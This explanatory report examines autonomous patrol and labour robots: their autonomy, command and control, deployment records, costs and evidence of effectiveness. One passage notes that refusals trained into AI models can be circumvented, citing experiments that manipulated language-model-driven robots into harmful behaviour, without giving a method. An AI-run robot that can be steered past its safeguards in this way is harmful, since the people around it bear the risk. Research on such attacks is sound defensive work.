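# Autonomous mobile robots as security and labour forces: command, control and misuse

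## Robot fleets, and what it means to command one

An autonomous mobile robot moves around and does tasks without a person continuously steering it. It may have wheels, four legs or a roughly human shape. A fleet is a group of many robots that people manage through shared software. A robot force is a fleet that works as guards, labourers or both under one chain of command.

Police and security companies already use such machines on a small scale. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports that 15 robots in Hangzhou, China, direct traffic and warn riders without helmets, but cannot arrest anyone. In the United States, Proof News found at least 21 deployments of security robots over the past decade, according to Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026). An Argentine police centre is testing a four-legged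 robot and a humanoid, but neither is ready to patrol public streets because both still run basic, factory-programmed routines and movements, according to iProfesional's *Evalúan el uso de robots cuadrúpedos y humanoides en la policía* (2026).

### What the bodies can do

Wheeled robots suit pavements, car parks and corridors. The K5, a patrol robot from the American company Knightscope, is 164 cm tall, weighs 190 kg and moves at up to 3 miles an hour, according to Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025). Knightscope says it can cover surfaces and ramps that meet American accessibility rules, as well as the slopes of parking garages. It drives around speed bumps. It can go roughly where a wheelchair can, but it cannot use stairs. It has all-round video, a thermal camera, a number-plate reader and an intercom, but no arms, so it cannot open a door or hold on to anybody. Pavement delivery robots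 are mostly cargo boxes on wheels with much the same limits, and somebody usually has to come to the entrance to collect the parcel.

Robots with legs can reach parts of a building that wheeled robots can't. Spot, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, weighs 33.8 kg and walks at up to 1.6 metres a second, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications*. It can climb ordinary American stairs, slopes of 30 degrees and single steps of 30 cm, according to the company's developer page, *About Spot*. An optional arm lets operators open doors and pick things up, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Government & Public Safety Kit* (2023). Spot's weak point is its battery, which lasts about 90 minutes on a charge. At top speed, the robot would cover less than 9 km in that time, and 24 hours of walking would use 16 charges. Both Spot and the K5 move at a walking pace, so anyone who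 can jog can outrun them.

The case for humanoids is that stairs, door handles, shelves and tools already fit the human body, so a machine of the same shape could in principle use them as they are. The case is strongest for homes, but the work there is also hardest, because no two homes have the same layout and most household jobs involve handling objects. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, reports that in 2023 one maker, Apptronik, hoped its humanoid would do thousands of tasks and cost less than an average car. Manufacturers now build humanoids by the thousand, but the Argentine trial suggests that police work, at least, is still some way off. The label "humanoid" can also mislead. Press reports apply it to the Hangzhou traffic robot, which has wheels instead of legs, though it is human height (1.88 m) and has two seven-jointed arms that make the standard police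 gestures in time with the signals.

### Three things called autonomy

Suppose a security manager tells a patrol robot to check the back doors of a row of shops. Without anyone steering it, the robot keeps to the pavement and avoids a pram, which is one kind of autonomy. It also chooses how to do the task, picking the order of the doors and going round the block when it finds the alley shut. A third kind would be choosing which task to do, such as deciding that the shops, rather than the school, need checking tonight.

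People use "autonomous" for all three, often in the same sentence. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Scharre (2015) argued that the word means nothing until the speaker names the task. A self-driving car, for example, drives itself to a destination that a person chooses. Scharre also warned against inferring a machine's independence from its intelligence. A land mine is about as simple as a toaster, but once someone has armed it, no human controls when it goes off.

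The Hangzhou robots show the usual mixture of autonomous movement and human choice of task. AsiaOne reports that from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. the robots move between set positions at a junction without remote control, while traffic police monitor and dispatch them from a central platform.

Most of the recent progress concerns the choice of how. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of robot security research, sort robots into three generations. Early industrial machines repeated fixed movements. Their successors mapped their surroundings and calculated a path through them, but had no grasp of what the things around them were. The newest run on foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on text, images and other data, and these can take an open-ended instruction in ordinary language. The survey writes the planning step as

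$$p_t = G(u, o_{\le t})$$

where *u* is the instruction, *o* is everything the robot has observed up to time *t*, and *p* is the plan that comes out. A further step turns the plan and the observations into an action. Everything on the left-hand side is the machine's work. The instruction *u* comes from outside, so even in the newest design the choice of task belongs to whoever supplies *u*.

That is less reassuring than it looks, because instructions can be vague. If *u* is "check the six back doors", the robot has little left to decide. If *u* is "keep the square orderly", its planner must work out who counts as disorderly and what to do about them, so in choosing how to follow the instruction it also makes most of the decision about what to do. Isaacs and colleagues call it "executive control" when an operator sets only a high-level goal and the robot carries it out, and they note that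 some robots already patrol this way without human supervision. They add that one robot can be at different points on the scale for different jobs, with a person steering it for one and nobody watching it for the next.

### Who steers and who approves

The shop patrol also helps define four terms for a person's part in what a robot does. The robot turns into the service alley and finds a van blocking the way. In teleoperation, a guard in a control room looks through the robot's cameras and uses a joystick to steer it past the van. In remote assistance, the robot sends the guard a picture and a question, the guard answers "go through the loading bay", and the robot then drives itself.

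Engineers worked out this distinction for self-driving vehicles. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the industry's standard definitions, used nearly the same example, in which a driverless car can pass a double-parked vehicle only by crossing a double yellow line. A person at the operations centre may steer the car past or send it instructions. Wendling called this one of the thorniest issues the committee had tackled. The car is officially classed as Level 3 automation if the person drives it and Level 4 if the person only instructs it.

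Definitions differ on where remote assistance ends and remote driving begins. BSI (2023), the British standards body, limits remote assistance to information or advice prompted by an event, and excludes immediate safety-critical intervention. Its definition of remote driving includes merely monitoring the road while ready to step in at once for safety, so a guard who watches the alley on a screen with one hand over a stop button would count as the driver. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, avoids the word "teleoperation" because the literature does not define it consistently. For fleets, the useful definition of teleoperation is the narrow one, direct steering by a person at a distance, which excludes a guard who only watches.

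The other pair of terms concerns approval. After the robot passes the van, its cameras pick up a man standing at a back door, and it could play a recorded warning. With a human in the loop, the robot needs the guard's approval each time it plays a warning. With a human on the loop, it plays the warning after, say, ten seconds unless the guard cancels. The two arrangements may look identical while the guard is alert, but if the guard is asleep or busy with another robot, the man hears a warning only under the second arrangement.

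These phrases describe a person's role in a single decision, but people apply them to whole machines. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that they have an obvious appeal as a simple picture of where people stand in an automated process. Under the United States weapons policy summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a missile that guides itself all the way to its target can still count as "human in the loop", because a person selected the target. *Principles into Practice*, a text on the ethics of military AI, complains more generally that many who say "in the loop" never specify which loop. In the alley, the guard is out of the loop for the robot's steering, on the loop for its route and in the loop for its warnings, all within a minute or so.

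### Command and control

Command is the recognised authority to set a fleet's tasks and limits. Control is the technical means of making robots carry out, change or stop a task. The phrase "command and control" comes from the armed forces, which have never quite settled the boundary between the two. The notes to the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6 Command and Control* quote the traditional American definitions, in which command is the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates" and control is the pressure that gets an agent or group to respond as directed. The manual's main text instead describes control mostly as feedback, the flow of information that lets a commander correct course.

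In *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control*, Pigeau and McCann replaced NATO's official definitions, which they found circular. They define control as structures and procedures, including regulations, equipment and even the chain of command. Command is the human will that creates these, starts and stops them, and changes them when they no longer fit. An officer who passes an order down unaltered is therefore controlling, and commands only when adapting the order to the situation. Their founding assumption is that only humans command, and they support it with two arguments. The first, that only people think flexibly enough to solve unexpected problems, has weakened since 2002 because robots can now plan from open-ended instructions. The second, that only humans accept responsibility for the result, has held up better, because a town can dismiss or prosecute a police chief but not, in any meaningful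 sense, a robot.

For a robot force the practical point is that command and control can come apart, and two invented cases show how.

In the first case, a town's elected council lawfully runs its patrol robots through the chief of police. One night a faulty software update stops the robots from accepting messages. The chief orders them away from a street where an ambulance needs to pass. The order is lawful, and everyone with a say agrees with it. The chief still has command of the robots but no control over them, because they carry on with their existing schedule.

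In the second case the software works perfectly, but the town has dismissed a supervisor without cancelling the supervisor's password. With an interface like the K5's, that password may be enough to control the robots. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Knightscope K5 robot* describes an interface that runs in a web browser and lets clients change patrol schedules, order a robot to park itself or set off alarms. The former supervisor logs in from home and sends the patrols to the far side of town, and every robot promptly complies. The former supervisor has control but not command, and the robots detect nothing wrong.

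A human force would probably have handled the second case better. U.S. Marine Corps doctrine distinguishes official authority, which comes from rank and law, from personal authority, which subordinates grant because of a person's reputation and character. According to the doctrine, official authority is rarely enough by itself. Guards who know that their supervisor lost the job last week will ignore the supervisor's calls. A robot checks a credential, so personal authority doesn't affect whether it obeys.

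### What people can do that robots cannot

Human guards and workers are expensive, and they sometimes fall asleep on duty, take bribes, or use violence that nobody ordered. These problems make machines appealing, and Cao Hui, who heads the unmanned-systems centre at SUPCON, the maker of the Hangzhou robots, told AsiaOne that a robot "doesn't get tired".

A person can refuse an order, report it to someone else, or resign. Anyone who commands people has to allow for that, and does so constantly in small ways. Pigeau and McCann use the example of work-to-rule, in which employees protest by doing exactly what the rulebook requires and no more. It can hold up a whole factory, because most businesses rely on the good will of their staff to deal with everything the rules leave out. The U.S. Marine Corps manual concedes that commanders could not make people behave like "mindless robots" even if they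 wanted to. That remark is about the confusion of war, but in a town the same stubbornness is also a safeguard, because a chief who gives a bad order needs many people to go along with it, and any of them may tell others about it.

How much safety this provides is debatable. Soldiers and police have sometimes refused orders to act against their own public and sometimes obeyed them. Robots could also be built to refuse certain orders. Their software might, for example, reject any order to enter a home that lacks a warrant number, and it could well apply that rule more consistently than a tired guard would. But anyone with the power to rewrite the software could remove the rule. Where an AI model has learned its refusals in training, people may also be able to get around them. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers manipulated robots run by language models, including a commercial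 four-legged one, into harmful behaviour.

### An example town

Some questions about robot forces, such as how many supervisors a fleet needs, depend on numbers, so it helps to have one town in mind. Suppose it has 50,000 residents and a single force of 200 robots, of which 150 do labour such as carrying goods and cleaning, and 50 patrol. That makes one robot for every 250 residents and one patrol robot for every 1,000. Fewer would be on the street at any moment, because they have to recharge. If the patrol robots had Spot's 90-minute battery and took as long to recharge as to patrol, about 25 would be out at once.

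The town is only an illustration. No town is known to have such a force, though coverage of municipal robots is patchy and one could exist unreported. The largest police fleet in that coverage is SUPCON's, which had nearly 50 traffic robots across about eight Chinese cities in August 2026, by the company's own count. AsiaOne reports that SUPCON expected to have close to 200 by the end of the year. The example town, with 50,000 people, would have about that many by itself.

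## Patrol and guard robots: what they do and how well they work

In the patrol systems that cities and makers have described, the robot does most of the work of following a route, sensing its surroundings, detecting anything unusual and sending an alert. A person working remotely then judges the alert and, if it looks serious, a guard or police officer goes to the spot.

### From route to response

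In February 2026, the city of Salem, Oregon, put three robots from Daxbot, an Oregon company, into a downtown parking garage that had a problem with reckless driving, trespassing and parties. The robots are three feet tall and have digital eyes that can turn into hearts. Two of them patrolled in shifts from 4 p.m. to 7 a.m., on a schedule set by people, while the third was a spare, according to Salem Reporter's *City tests security robots in Salem parking garage*.

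Driving a known route is the most mature step, but it still leads to accidents. In 2016 a Knightscope robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre rolled over a 16-month-old boy's foot. The company said the robot had veered to avoid the child, who ran backwards into it. In 2017 another Knightscope robot fell into a fountain in Washington. *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, an investigation 404 Media published with Proof News in August 2026, reports both accidents.

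The robots also sense their surroundings automatically. The Hangzhou traffic robots use cameras and radar, but strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect both, according to a Reuters report carried by CP24, a Canadian news channel. Singapore's airport police use a robot with an extendable mast, which gives their operations room an unobstructed all-round view, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Operationalisation Of Patrol Robots At Changi Airport Terminal 4* (2023).

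Designs differ most in what they count as unusual. In Salem, any person counted. When a robot detected someone, trained staff in Philomath began watching live, according to City of Salem's *Security Robot to Launch at Pringle Parkade* (2026). The software only had to distinguish people from objects such as pillars, not work out whether the person beside a car owned it.

The Hangzhou robots recognise particular offences, such as riding without a helmet or stopping over the line, and issue warnings themselves. Their maker, SUPCON, puts their accuracy above 95 per cent, but many of their warnings could still be wrong. Suppose a robot classifies 95 per cent of riders correctly, with or without helmets, and 50 of every 1,000 riders have no helmet. It would correctly warn 47 or 48 of those 50, but it would also wrongly warn 5 per cent of the other 950, which is another 47 or 48 people, so half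 of its warnings would be mistaken. It is unclear from the published figure whether SUPCON means this kind of accuracy or that 95 per cent of the warnings are correct.

A mistaken reminder about a helmet does little harm, but a false alarm that sends a guard across town wastes the guard's time. The rarer real incidents are, the larger the share of alerts that are false. This is a good reason to have a person check each alert before anyone responds.

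In Salem that person was the employee in Philomath. If the camera showed somebody walking to a car, the robot moved on. For vandalism or a party, the employee could call the city's contracted guards, who would leave their rounds elsewhere. For an injury or a crime in progress, the employee would call 911. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* describes much the same decision in a patrol system that students built in 2026. The robot goes to a flagged spot, the officer's screen switches to live video, and the officer either confirms the emergency or dismisses it. The students' example of a false alarm is people playing frisbee. Either way, the robot stays at the spot until the officer clicks a button.

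Knightscope sells a version with more levels of staff. Knightscope says that in the design it took to a trade show in September 2026, an analyst verifies every event the machines escalate, a supervisor decides how to respond, and a licensed guard then goes to the scene. The company brings in the police only once "the legal threshold is met".

Robots help a little with the response itself. The ones at Changi can flash lights, sound a siren and broadcast messages to hold a cordon until officers arrive. Salem's could play a recording telling trespassers to leave. In both places, stopping or arresting someone was still a job for people.

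### The American record

Of the 21 or more American deployments that Proof News found since 2015, at least 13 have ended. Knightscope had won the most contracts and also lost the most. The reporters built their list from news articles and by contacting contract holders, so it probably leans towards city councils and police departments, because private sites get less coverage. In 2024 a single casino company had Knightscope robots at 10 of its properties, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope deploys security robots at casino and international airport* (2024), and Salem Reporter put Daxbot's security fleet at 30 to 40 machines across four states. Private clients can renew or cancel contracts without any news coverage, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the 62 per cent implied by 13 out of 21.

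The 13 also ended for different reasons, and only some of those reasons concern how well the robots worked.

Dublin, Ohio, got the least for its money. Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, reports that a Knightscope robot patrolled a parking garage there from 25 July 2025 to 12 May 2026 without identifying a criminal incident, issuing a ticket or helping with an arrest. The city had planned to use two robots for two years at a cost of $238,440, according to Guessing Headlights' *$67,548 Dublin Police Robot Sacked From Service Because It Failed to Assist*. The second robot never arrived, because the park it was due to patrol lacked the infrastructure and Knightscope needed longer to build it. Dublin paid $128,080 for the first year and expects $60,532 back, which would bring the cost to $67,548, or about $232 per day of patrol. A spokeswoman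 said only that the technology "did not fully meet our operational needs".

Dublin's report of zero incidents is hard to interpret, because the robot may have missed incidents, deterred thieves, or patrolled a garage where nothing would have happened anyway.

The San Antonio airport case is more damaging because the robot failed at the early steps of the job, which machines are supposed to do well. The job seemed to suit a robot, since it worked in a secure area, away from the public, and did not have to decide what was suspicious. When a door alarm sounded, it had to contact the command centre so that an official could check the badge of whoever had opened the door, according to the San Antonio Report. KSAT's *San Antonio airport to get 420 pound 'autonomous security robot'* (2024) reported that the city council voted 7–3 in February 2024 for a contract of up to five years and $109,000,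 starting with one year at $21,000. The airport dropped the robot after a one-month test. A spokesperson told Proof News that it had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way around, and that it did not respond efficiently to alarms.

Salem's robots may have reduced complaints about the garage. A police sergeant told Proof News that complaints were "drastically down" but could not tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices were the cause. The robots cost the city $12 an hour, about a third of the price of a contracted guard, or roughly $11,000 for the planned two months. Installing recorded cameras instead would have cost $187,000, enough for nearly three years of robot patrols at 15 hours a night. The pilot ended in April 2026, and the city cited a lack of further funding for robot security.

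In New York, escorting a security robot cost more than leasing it. A Knightscope K5 patrolled the Times Square subway station for two months from October 2023, then went into a storage room while the city kept paying for it. Fox News' *‘Kind of scary’* reports that the police told reporters they had leased it for $9 an hour, at a total cost of $12,250. Mayor Eric Adams called it a good investment. But two officers had to accompany it at all times, apparently to stop people vandalising it, according to Sommerfeldt's *NYPD ‘robocop’ no longer patrolling following end of pilot program*. 404 Media gives average pay of about $40,000 a year for American guards and roughly twice that for police officers. At the police rate, two officers cost about $77 an hour, more than eight times the price of the robot. Adams said that the escort would end with the pilot, but the robot never went back on patrol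 there.

Public opposition ended some programmes before anyone could judge how well the robots worked. Montgomery County, Maryland, dropped a garage security robot during testing because residents, many of them immigrants, feared surveillance, according to FOX 5 DC's *Montgomery County ends security robot pilot program amid community concerns about surveillance*. New York's police had returned a leased Boston Dynamics robot dog in 2021 after a similar outcry. These cases provide evidence about public trust but not about the robots' effect on crime.

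The hourly price is the best commercial argument for patrol robots, but it can exclude the cost of the people who judge and respond to alerts. Knightscope seems to have reached the same conclusion about its own business. Its finance chief told investors in November 2025 that adoption of robots was "still uneven" (MarketBeat transcript, 2025). On 27 February 2026 the company bought Event Risk, a firm of human guards, and it now says it has a workforce of more than 400 (Knightscope, 2026).

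After the purchase, the company's quarterly revenue rose to $9.0 million in the second quarter of 2026, from $2.7 million a year earlier. Knightscope (2026) attributes the growth to the guards. The net loss also grew, from $6.3 million to $14.1 million. The company's next robot, the K7, was still a prototype in August, with first deployments due by the end of the year.

The purchase could be a retreat from robots, or it could equally be a sensible attempt to own the whole sequence from route to response. The company was still working out the combination in November, when executives took analysts' questions about it, according to Bosch (2026), in *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges*.

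### Huntington Park's numbers

One set of official figures favours Knightscope's robots. Police in Huntington Park, California, compared figures for June to December 2018, before they had a robot, with those for the same months of 2019, when a Knightscope robot was on patrol. The figures, published in Government Fleet's *Calif. City Deploys Autonomous Security Robot* (2020), cover only the area the robot patrolled.

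| | 2018, no robot | 2019, with robot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime reports | 48 | 26 | −46% |
| Arrests | 11 | 14 | +27% |
| Citations | 120 | 38 | −68% |
| All entries of police activity | 277 | 249 | −10% |

(Government Fleet printed the change in arrests as a reduction, but 14 is more than 11.)

Luck is the first thing to rule out. If crimes happen independently of one another, the typical random gap between two counts is about the square root of their sum. For crime reports, the actual gap divided by the typical one is

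$$\frac{48-26}{\sqrt{48+26}} = \frac{22}{8.6} \approx 2.6$$

If crimes were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. Crimes cluster, since one thief can break into ten cars in a week, so a chance gap is more likely than that, but something probably changed. For arrests the same ratio is only 0.6, so the 27 per cent rise could easily be noise.

These figures don't show what caused the change. A prolific thief may have moved away or gone to prison. The police may have changed how much they patrolled the area in 2019. If the city chose the spot because 2018 had been a bad year there, the next year would probably have been better anyway (regression to the mean). Citations are an even weaker measure, because an officer has to write each one. The fall from 120 to 38 might only mean that officers spent less time in the area, perhaps because they had a robot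 there.

A comparison site would remove much of this doubt. Let *C* be the number of crime reports at a similar place nearby with no robot. The estimated effect of the robot is then the change at its own site minus the change at the other one:

$$\text{effect} = (26-48) - (C_{2019}-C_{2018})$$

Suppose crime reports at the other place fell from 50 to 30. The robot's effect would then be −22 + 20, or two fewer crime reports, which is almost nothing. If reports there stayed at 50, the effect would be 22 fewer. Huntington Park's figures don't include *C*, so they are equally consistent with both cases.

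If crime reports, arrests and citations are separate parts of the total, the remaining entries for police activity rose from 98 to 171, an increase of 74 per cent. The published figures don't include a description of these entries, and the increase would need explaining before anyone called the pilot a success.

Supporters can also read the headline numbers as favourable whether they rise or fall. A National Geographic article about Knightscope's founder quoted both the fall in crime reports and the rise in arrests. A supporter can attribute the fall in reports to deterrence and the rise in arrests to the robot's help in catching people. If crime reports had risen instead, a supporter could have credited the robot with spotting more crime.

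### Announcements, contracts and working service

Elsewhere the business is growing, but much of the growth consists of announcements, which are weak evidence of working robots. Knightscope announced the San Antonio airport robot as a new deployment in a September 2024 press release, so anyone counting deployments that month would have included it.

Some proposals have not reached a contract. *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in August 2026 that officials had seen at least one presentation by Foundation, an American maker of humanoid robots. Its founder, Sankaet Pathak, said the company was in talks with nearly every national security body. Any contract was still some way off. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are at a similar stage with driverless patrol cars, which would follow preset routes downtown and stream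 video to the police department's crime centre, according to *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (2026).

UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoids, has a $37 million contract covering the Fangchenggang crossing on China's border with Vietnam, according to IBTimes UK's *China Deploys Robots to Patrol Border Crossings as 'Embodied AI' Goes Public*. The robots' jobs include guiding queues, answering travellers' questions, patrolling corridors and checking the seals on cargo containers. They can change their own batteries, which would help with the short running time that limits most legged machines. The work was due to start in December 2025, but the report came out before it began and contains no results.

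Asylon, which adapts Boston Dynamics' Spot for security work, signed the largest American deal in October 2026, a five-year, $17 million contract with the guard company Securitas. *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the contract covers 26 drones and robot dogs at an unnamed operator of critical infrastructure, working alongside on-site and remote human teams. That comes to about $131,000 per machine per year. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes just over four full-time guards, or about $168,000 a year in average wages. The price is therefore plausible if each machine replaces one such post, but poor value if the guards stay. Koetsier adds that a "crime index" fell 13 per cent at logistics companies using these systems, but gives no baseline, comparison or definition of the index.

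Hangzhou began with a single test robot and then put 15 to work around West Lake for the May Day holiday, according to Jungco (2026), in *China’s Robocops Are Scaling Up After 170,000 Traffic Warnings*. If all 15 worked every day until mid-August, 170,000 warnings would be about 100 a day from each, or one every six or seven minutes of an 11-hour shift, which is believable at a busy junction.

SUPCON also says that the robots helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40 per cent. This claim has the same weakness as Huntington Park's, and SUPCON sells the robots. Reuters could not verify the figures, and the traffic police did not respond to its request for comment. The starting month could also matter a lot, because if SUPCON measured the fall from a May that began with holiday crowds, some of it would have happened without any robots.

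Jungco suggests that traffic duty suits today's robots because the positions, gestures and warnings are all fixed in advance. Another advantage is that when a robot tells a rider to put on a helmet, the warning is the whole response, so nobody in a control room has to judge the case and no officer has to come. Night patrols of a parking garage still need people for both steps, which may partly explain why SUPCON's fleet is growing while American cities have been sending their robots back.

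Singapore has the longest-running service of this group. Its police have used patrol robots at Changi Airport's Terminal 4 since April 2023 and plan to expand to other terminals and some public transport sites from 2027, according to Tan (2026) in *Unmanned, but never without a human touch*. The robots also carry defibrillators and let the public talk to an officer by video.

A police force's request for more robots after three years of using them is better evidence that they are useful than a press release, but it doesn't show whether they reduce crime. Both official accounts describe features rather than results, and a force may value a robot mainly for being visible. Singapore's humanoids are at an earlier stage. One, named CERA, tells stories about crime prevention and poses for photographs. Officials hope humanoids will help with dangerous police work and prison duties by 2028, according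 to CNN Indonesia's *Singapura bakal punya polisi robot humanoid AI 2028 nanti* (2026).

### Deterrent or theatre?

Supporters of patrol robots claim that they deter crime and let a few guards watch more ground. A Daxbot salesperson told Salem Reporter that the aim was to reduce calls to the police, because a physical presence deters crime. The city said that fixed cameras do not deter crime, and that a robot can move closer for a better angle. With a robot in each garage, a human guard could cover several garages and go where needed. Security Management's *From Guards to Guardians* (2025) takes a similar view of the whole profession, in which machines take over repetitive or dangerous tasks and people concentrate on judgement.

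Critics say the robots are mostly for show. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that they are "security theater, more optics than results". In the Legal Aid Society's *Statement in Response to Reporting that the NYPD Subway Robot* (2024), the lawyer Shane Ferro called New York's machine a "public gimmick". Ferro also complained to Sommerfeldt that the police had never explained what it could do that the cameras in Times Square weren't already doing. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, made a more technical objection to Proof News. Cummings said that AI systems do well in narrow conditions but can do "miserably" outside what they were trained on, while guards and police meet ambiguous situations every day.

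The two sides overlap more than they seem to. Deterrence depends on being seen, so a robot that is mainly for show can still deter crime. Ferguson accepts that visible cameras can sometimes prevent crime without anyone paying a guard. Knightscope also relies on appearances, writing in SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope Autonomous Security Force* that the K7 "draws the eye" and that the force behind it delivers the outcome.

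The main disagreement is over whether the robots still deter people who have got used to them. Adam Pioth, who often visited the Daxbots at a business campus in Tempe, Arizona, posted a popular video in which one demands that an onlooker leave and is outwitted. A thief who has seen that happen a few times has little reason to leave either, unless a guard sometimes turns up. So deterrence probably depends on the human response, which is what the robots' low hourly rate is meant to save money on.

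How much robots extend guards' sight depends on the site. In the Times Square station, a robot with four cameras added little because the station already had plenty. A robot can add more along miles of fence at a port or a power station, where the alternative is a guard driving past every few hours. On present evidence, this second claim is more convincing than the first, but mainly for large private sites, which have the least public data.

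### What a proper trial would measure

A fair test would randomly assign robots to some of a group of similar places, such as parking garages. Some of the others should get fixed cameras that someone watches, and some should get a guard who costs as much as the robot. Otherwise a good result might only show that any attention to a neglected garage helps. The researchers should choose their main measure before they start, so that nobody can pick whichever result looks favourable afterwards.

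Researchers should measure crime through victims' reports, insurance claims or regular counts of broken windows rather than the robots' own records, since a garage with a robot may record more crime simply because it has more cameras. They should also count crime in the surrounding streets, in case thieves move there.

Each step of the patrol also needs its own test. Actors could stage break-ins at random times while researchers record how many the robots detect, how many false alarms they raise, and how many minutes pass before a person arrives. San Antonio's problems showed up within a month of such use. The accounts should include every hour people spend escorting, rescuing, monitoring and repairing the robots, and every hour the robots are out of service. The trial should last at least a year so that the novelty can wear off.

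The number of sites matters a great deal. If a site expects $\lambda_0$ crime reports without a robot and $\lambda_1$ with one, then the number of sites needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\lambda_0+\lambda_1)}{(\lambda_0-\lambda_1)^2}$$

The two constants give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If robots cut crime by a fifth from a baseline of Huntington Park's 48 reports in seven months, to about 38, the trial needs eight sites with robots and eight without. To detect a 13 per cent cut, the fall that Koetsier reported for Asylon's customers, it needs 19 of each. Both numbers are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that the sites are alike and crimes don't cluster. A garage with as little crime as Dublin's could use a robot for years without collecting enough data to show an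 effect.

No American city in Proof News's account had nearly that many robots. The example town, with 50 patrol robots, could run a trial alone by drawing lots each season to choose which streets get a patrol. It would have to leave a gap of some weeks between seasons, because thieves may keep avoiding a street for a while after the robot leaves.

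## Robots as labour, and their reassignment to security

Three-quarters of the example town's robots would carry goods and clean rather than patrol, and in real fleets labour robots outnumber security robots by even more. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, while the largest known police fleet has about 50. A town that wanted more guards quickly might therefore first consider reassigning robots it already owned for other jobs.

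### What robots do well, and what they don't

Many of Amazon's robots are low, wheeled machines that slide under a rack of goods and carry it to a person. Other robots bring dishes to restaurant tables, scrub supermarket floors, deliver parcels along pavements and read gauges in industrial plants. On farms, driverless machines pull weeds between rows of crops. These robots work mainly because each does one job in a place that changes little from day to day.

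Humanoids haven't taken over these jobs. KEENON (2026), a Chinese company that makes both humanoid and specialised robots, says that specialised robots still handle frequent delivery and cleaning, while its humanoid prepares drinks and serves shoppers. This is fairly credible because the company would benefit from saying that its humanoid does more.

Humanoids have made the most progress in factories. Agibot, a Shanghai company that ships more humanoids than any other, began testing its wheeled Genie G2 at a tablet factory in Nanchang in December 2025. By May 2026 eight of the robots covered the whole quality inspection section, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). In a trial from 23 to 28 June, they loaded, unloaded and moved tablets around the clock. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*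 (2026) reports accuracy within 1 mm and a 100 per cent success rate at separating good tablets from faulty ones.

Those results come from Agibot, and the published account omits details a buyer would want. It doesn't include the number of tablets, and a perfect score on 300 is much weaker evidence than a perfect score on 30,000. It also omits how fast the robots worked compared with a person and how often somebody had to step in.

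The number of interventions matters most for a town. Eight robots working for six full days come to 1,152 robot-hours. If nobody stepped in during the trial, it would support a claim of at least about 380 hours between interventions, using the rule of thumb that divides the length of a failure-free run by three. If staff stepped in 50 times, the average would be 23 hours. A factory could manage with either rate because a technician is already in the room. The example town's 150 labour robots, working eight hours a day, would need help about three times a day at 380 hours and 52 times a day at 23, and somebody might have to cross town each time.

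Robot housework is still mostly at the trial stage. Chan (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, describes a Beijing cleaning service that sends a human cleaner with its robot, which sorts shoes, folds clothes and changes rubbish bags. Yang Ning, a customer, found the robot "amazing" to watch, but not very efficient and rather big for a small home. Neo, a home humanoid from the company 1X, costs $20,000 or $499 a month, moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that it still needs help with its chores.

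Robots that care for people are further off. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at the think tank New America, told Chan that there was "a long way to go" before people would feel comfortable leaving elderly relatives or children with a humanoid at home. Repair is difficult for many of the same reasons as housework, since every leaking pipe is in a different place, and a clumsy attempt can make the leak worse.

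### Built, shipped and working

Agibot had built a total of 15,000 robots by June 2026, counting from the start of mass production in August 2024. The Shanghai government's article says that the company "achieved production of 15,000 humanoid robots" in June, which could be misread as output for that month or year. Agibot had built 5,000 by the end of 2025, so about 10,000 date from the first half of 2026. Some of the robots may not be humanoids, because the company also makes a four-legged model. The total reached 20,000 in September, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026).

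Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counts the humanoids that makers ship. Makers may have built more robots than have reached customers, and some of the delivered robots may not be doing any work.

| Agibot robots | Number |
|---|---|
| Built from August 2024 to June 2026 | 15,000 |
| Built in the first half of 2026 | about 10,000 |
| Humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, by Counterpoint Research's count | about 9,700 |
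| Working on the Nanchang tablet line | 8 |

The last row covers only one of Agibot's sites. Others include a battery line at a car plant, and in November the company agreed to put dozens of robots on Lens Technology's smartphone test lines, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026). Even so, the factory jobs the company describes involve eight robots or a few dozen, while it has shipped thousands.

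The rest of the industry looks similar. Counterpoint put worldwide humanoid shipments at just over 22,000 in the first half of 2026. More than 60 per cent went into entertainment, research and data production, in which robots record examples for training other robots. Service and guidance took about 19 per cent, manufacturing 13 and warehousing 5. Factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in those six months, though probably fewer started useful work there, since some would still have been in testing.

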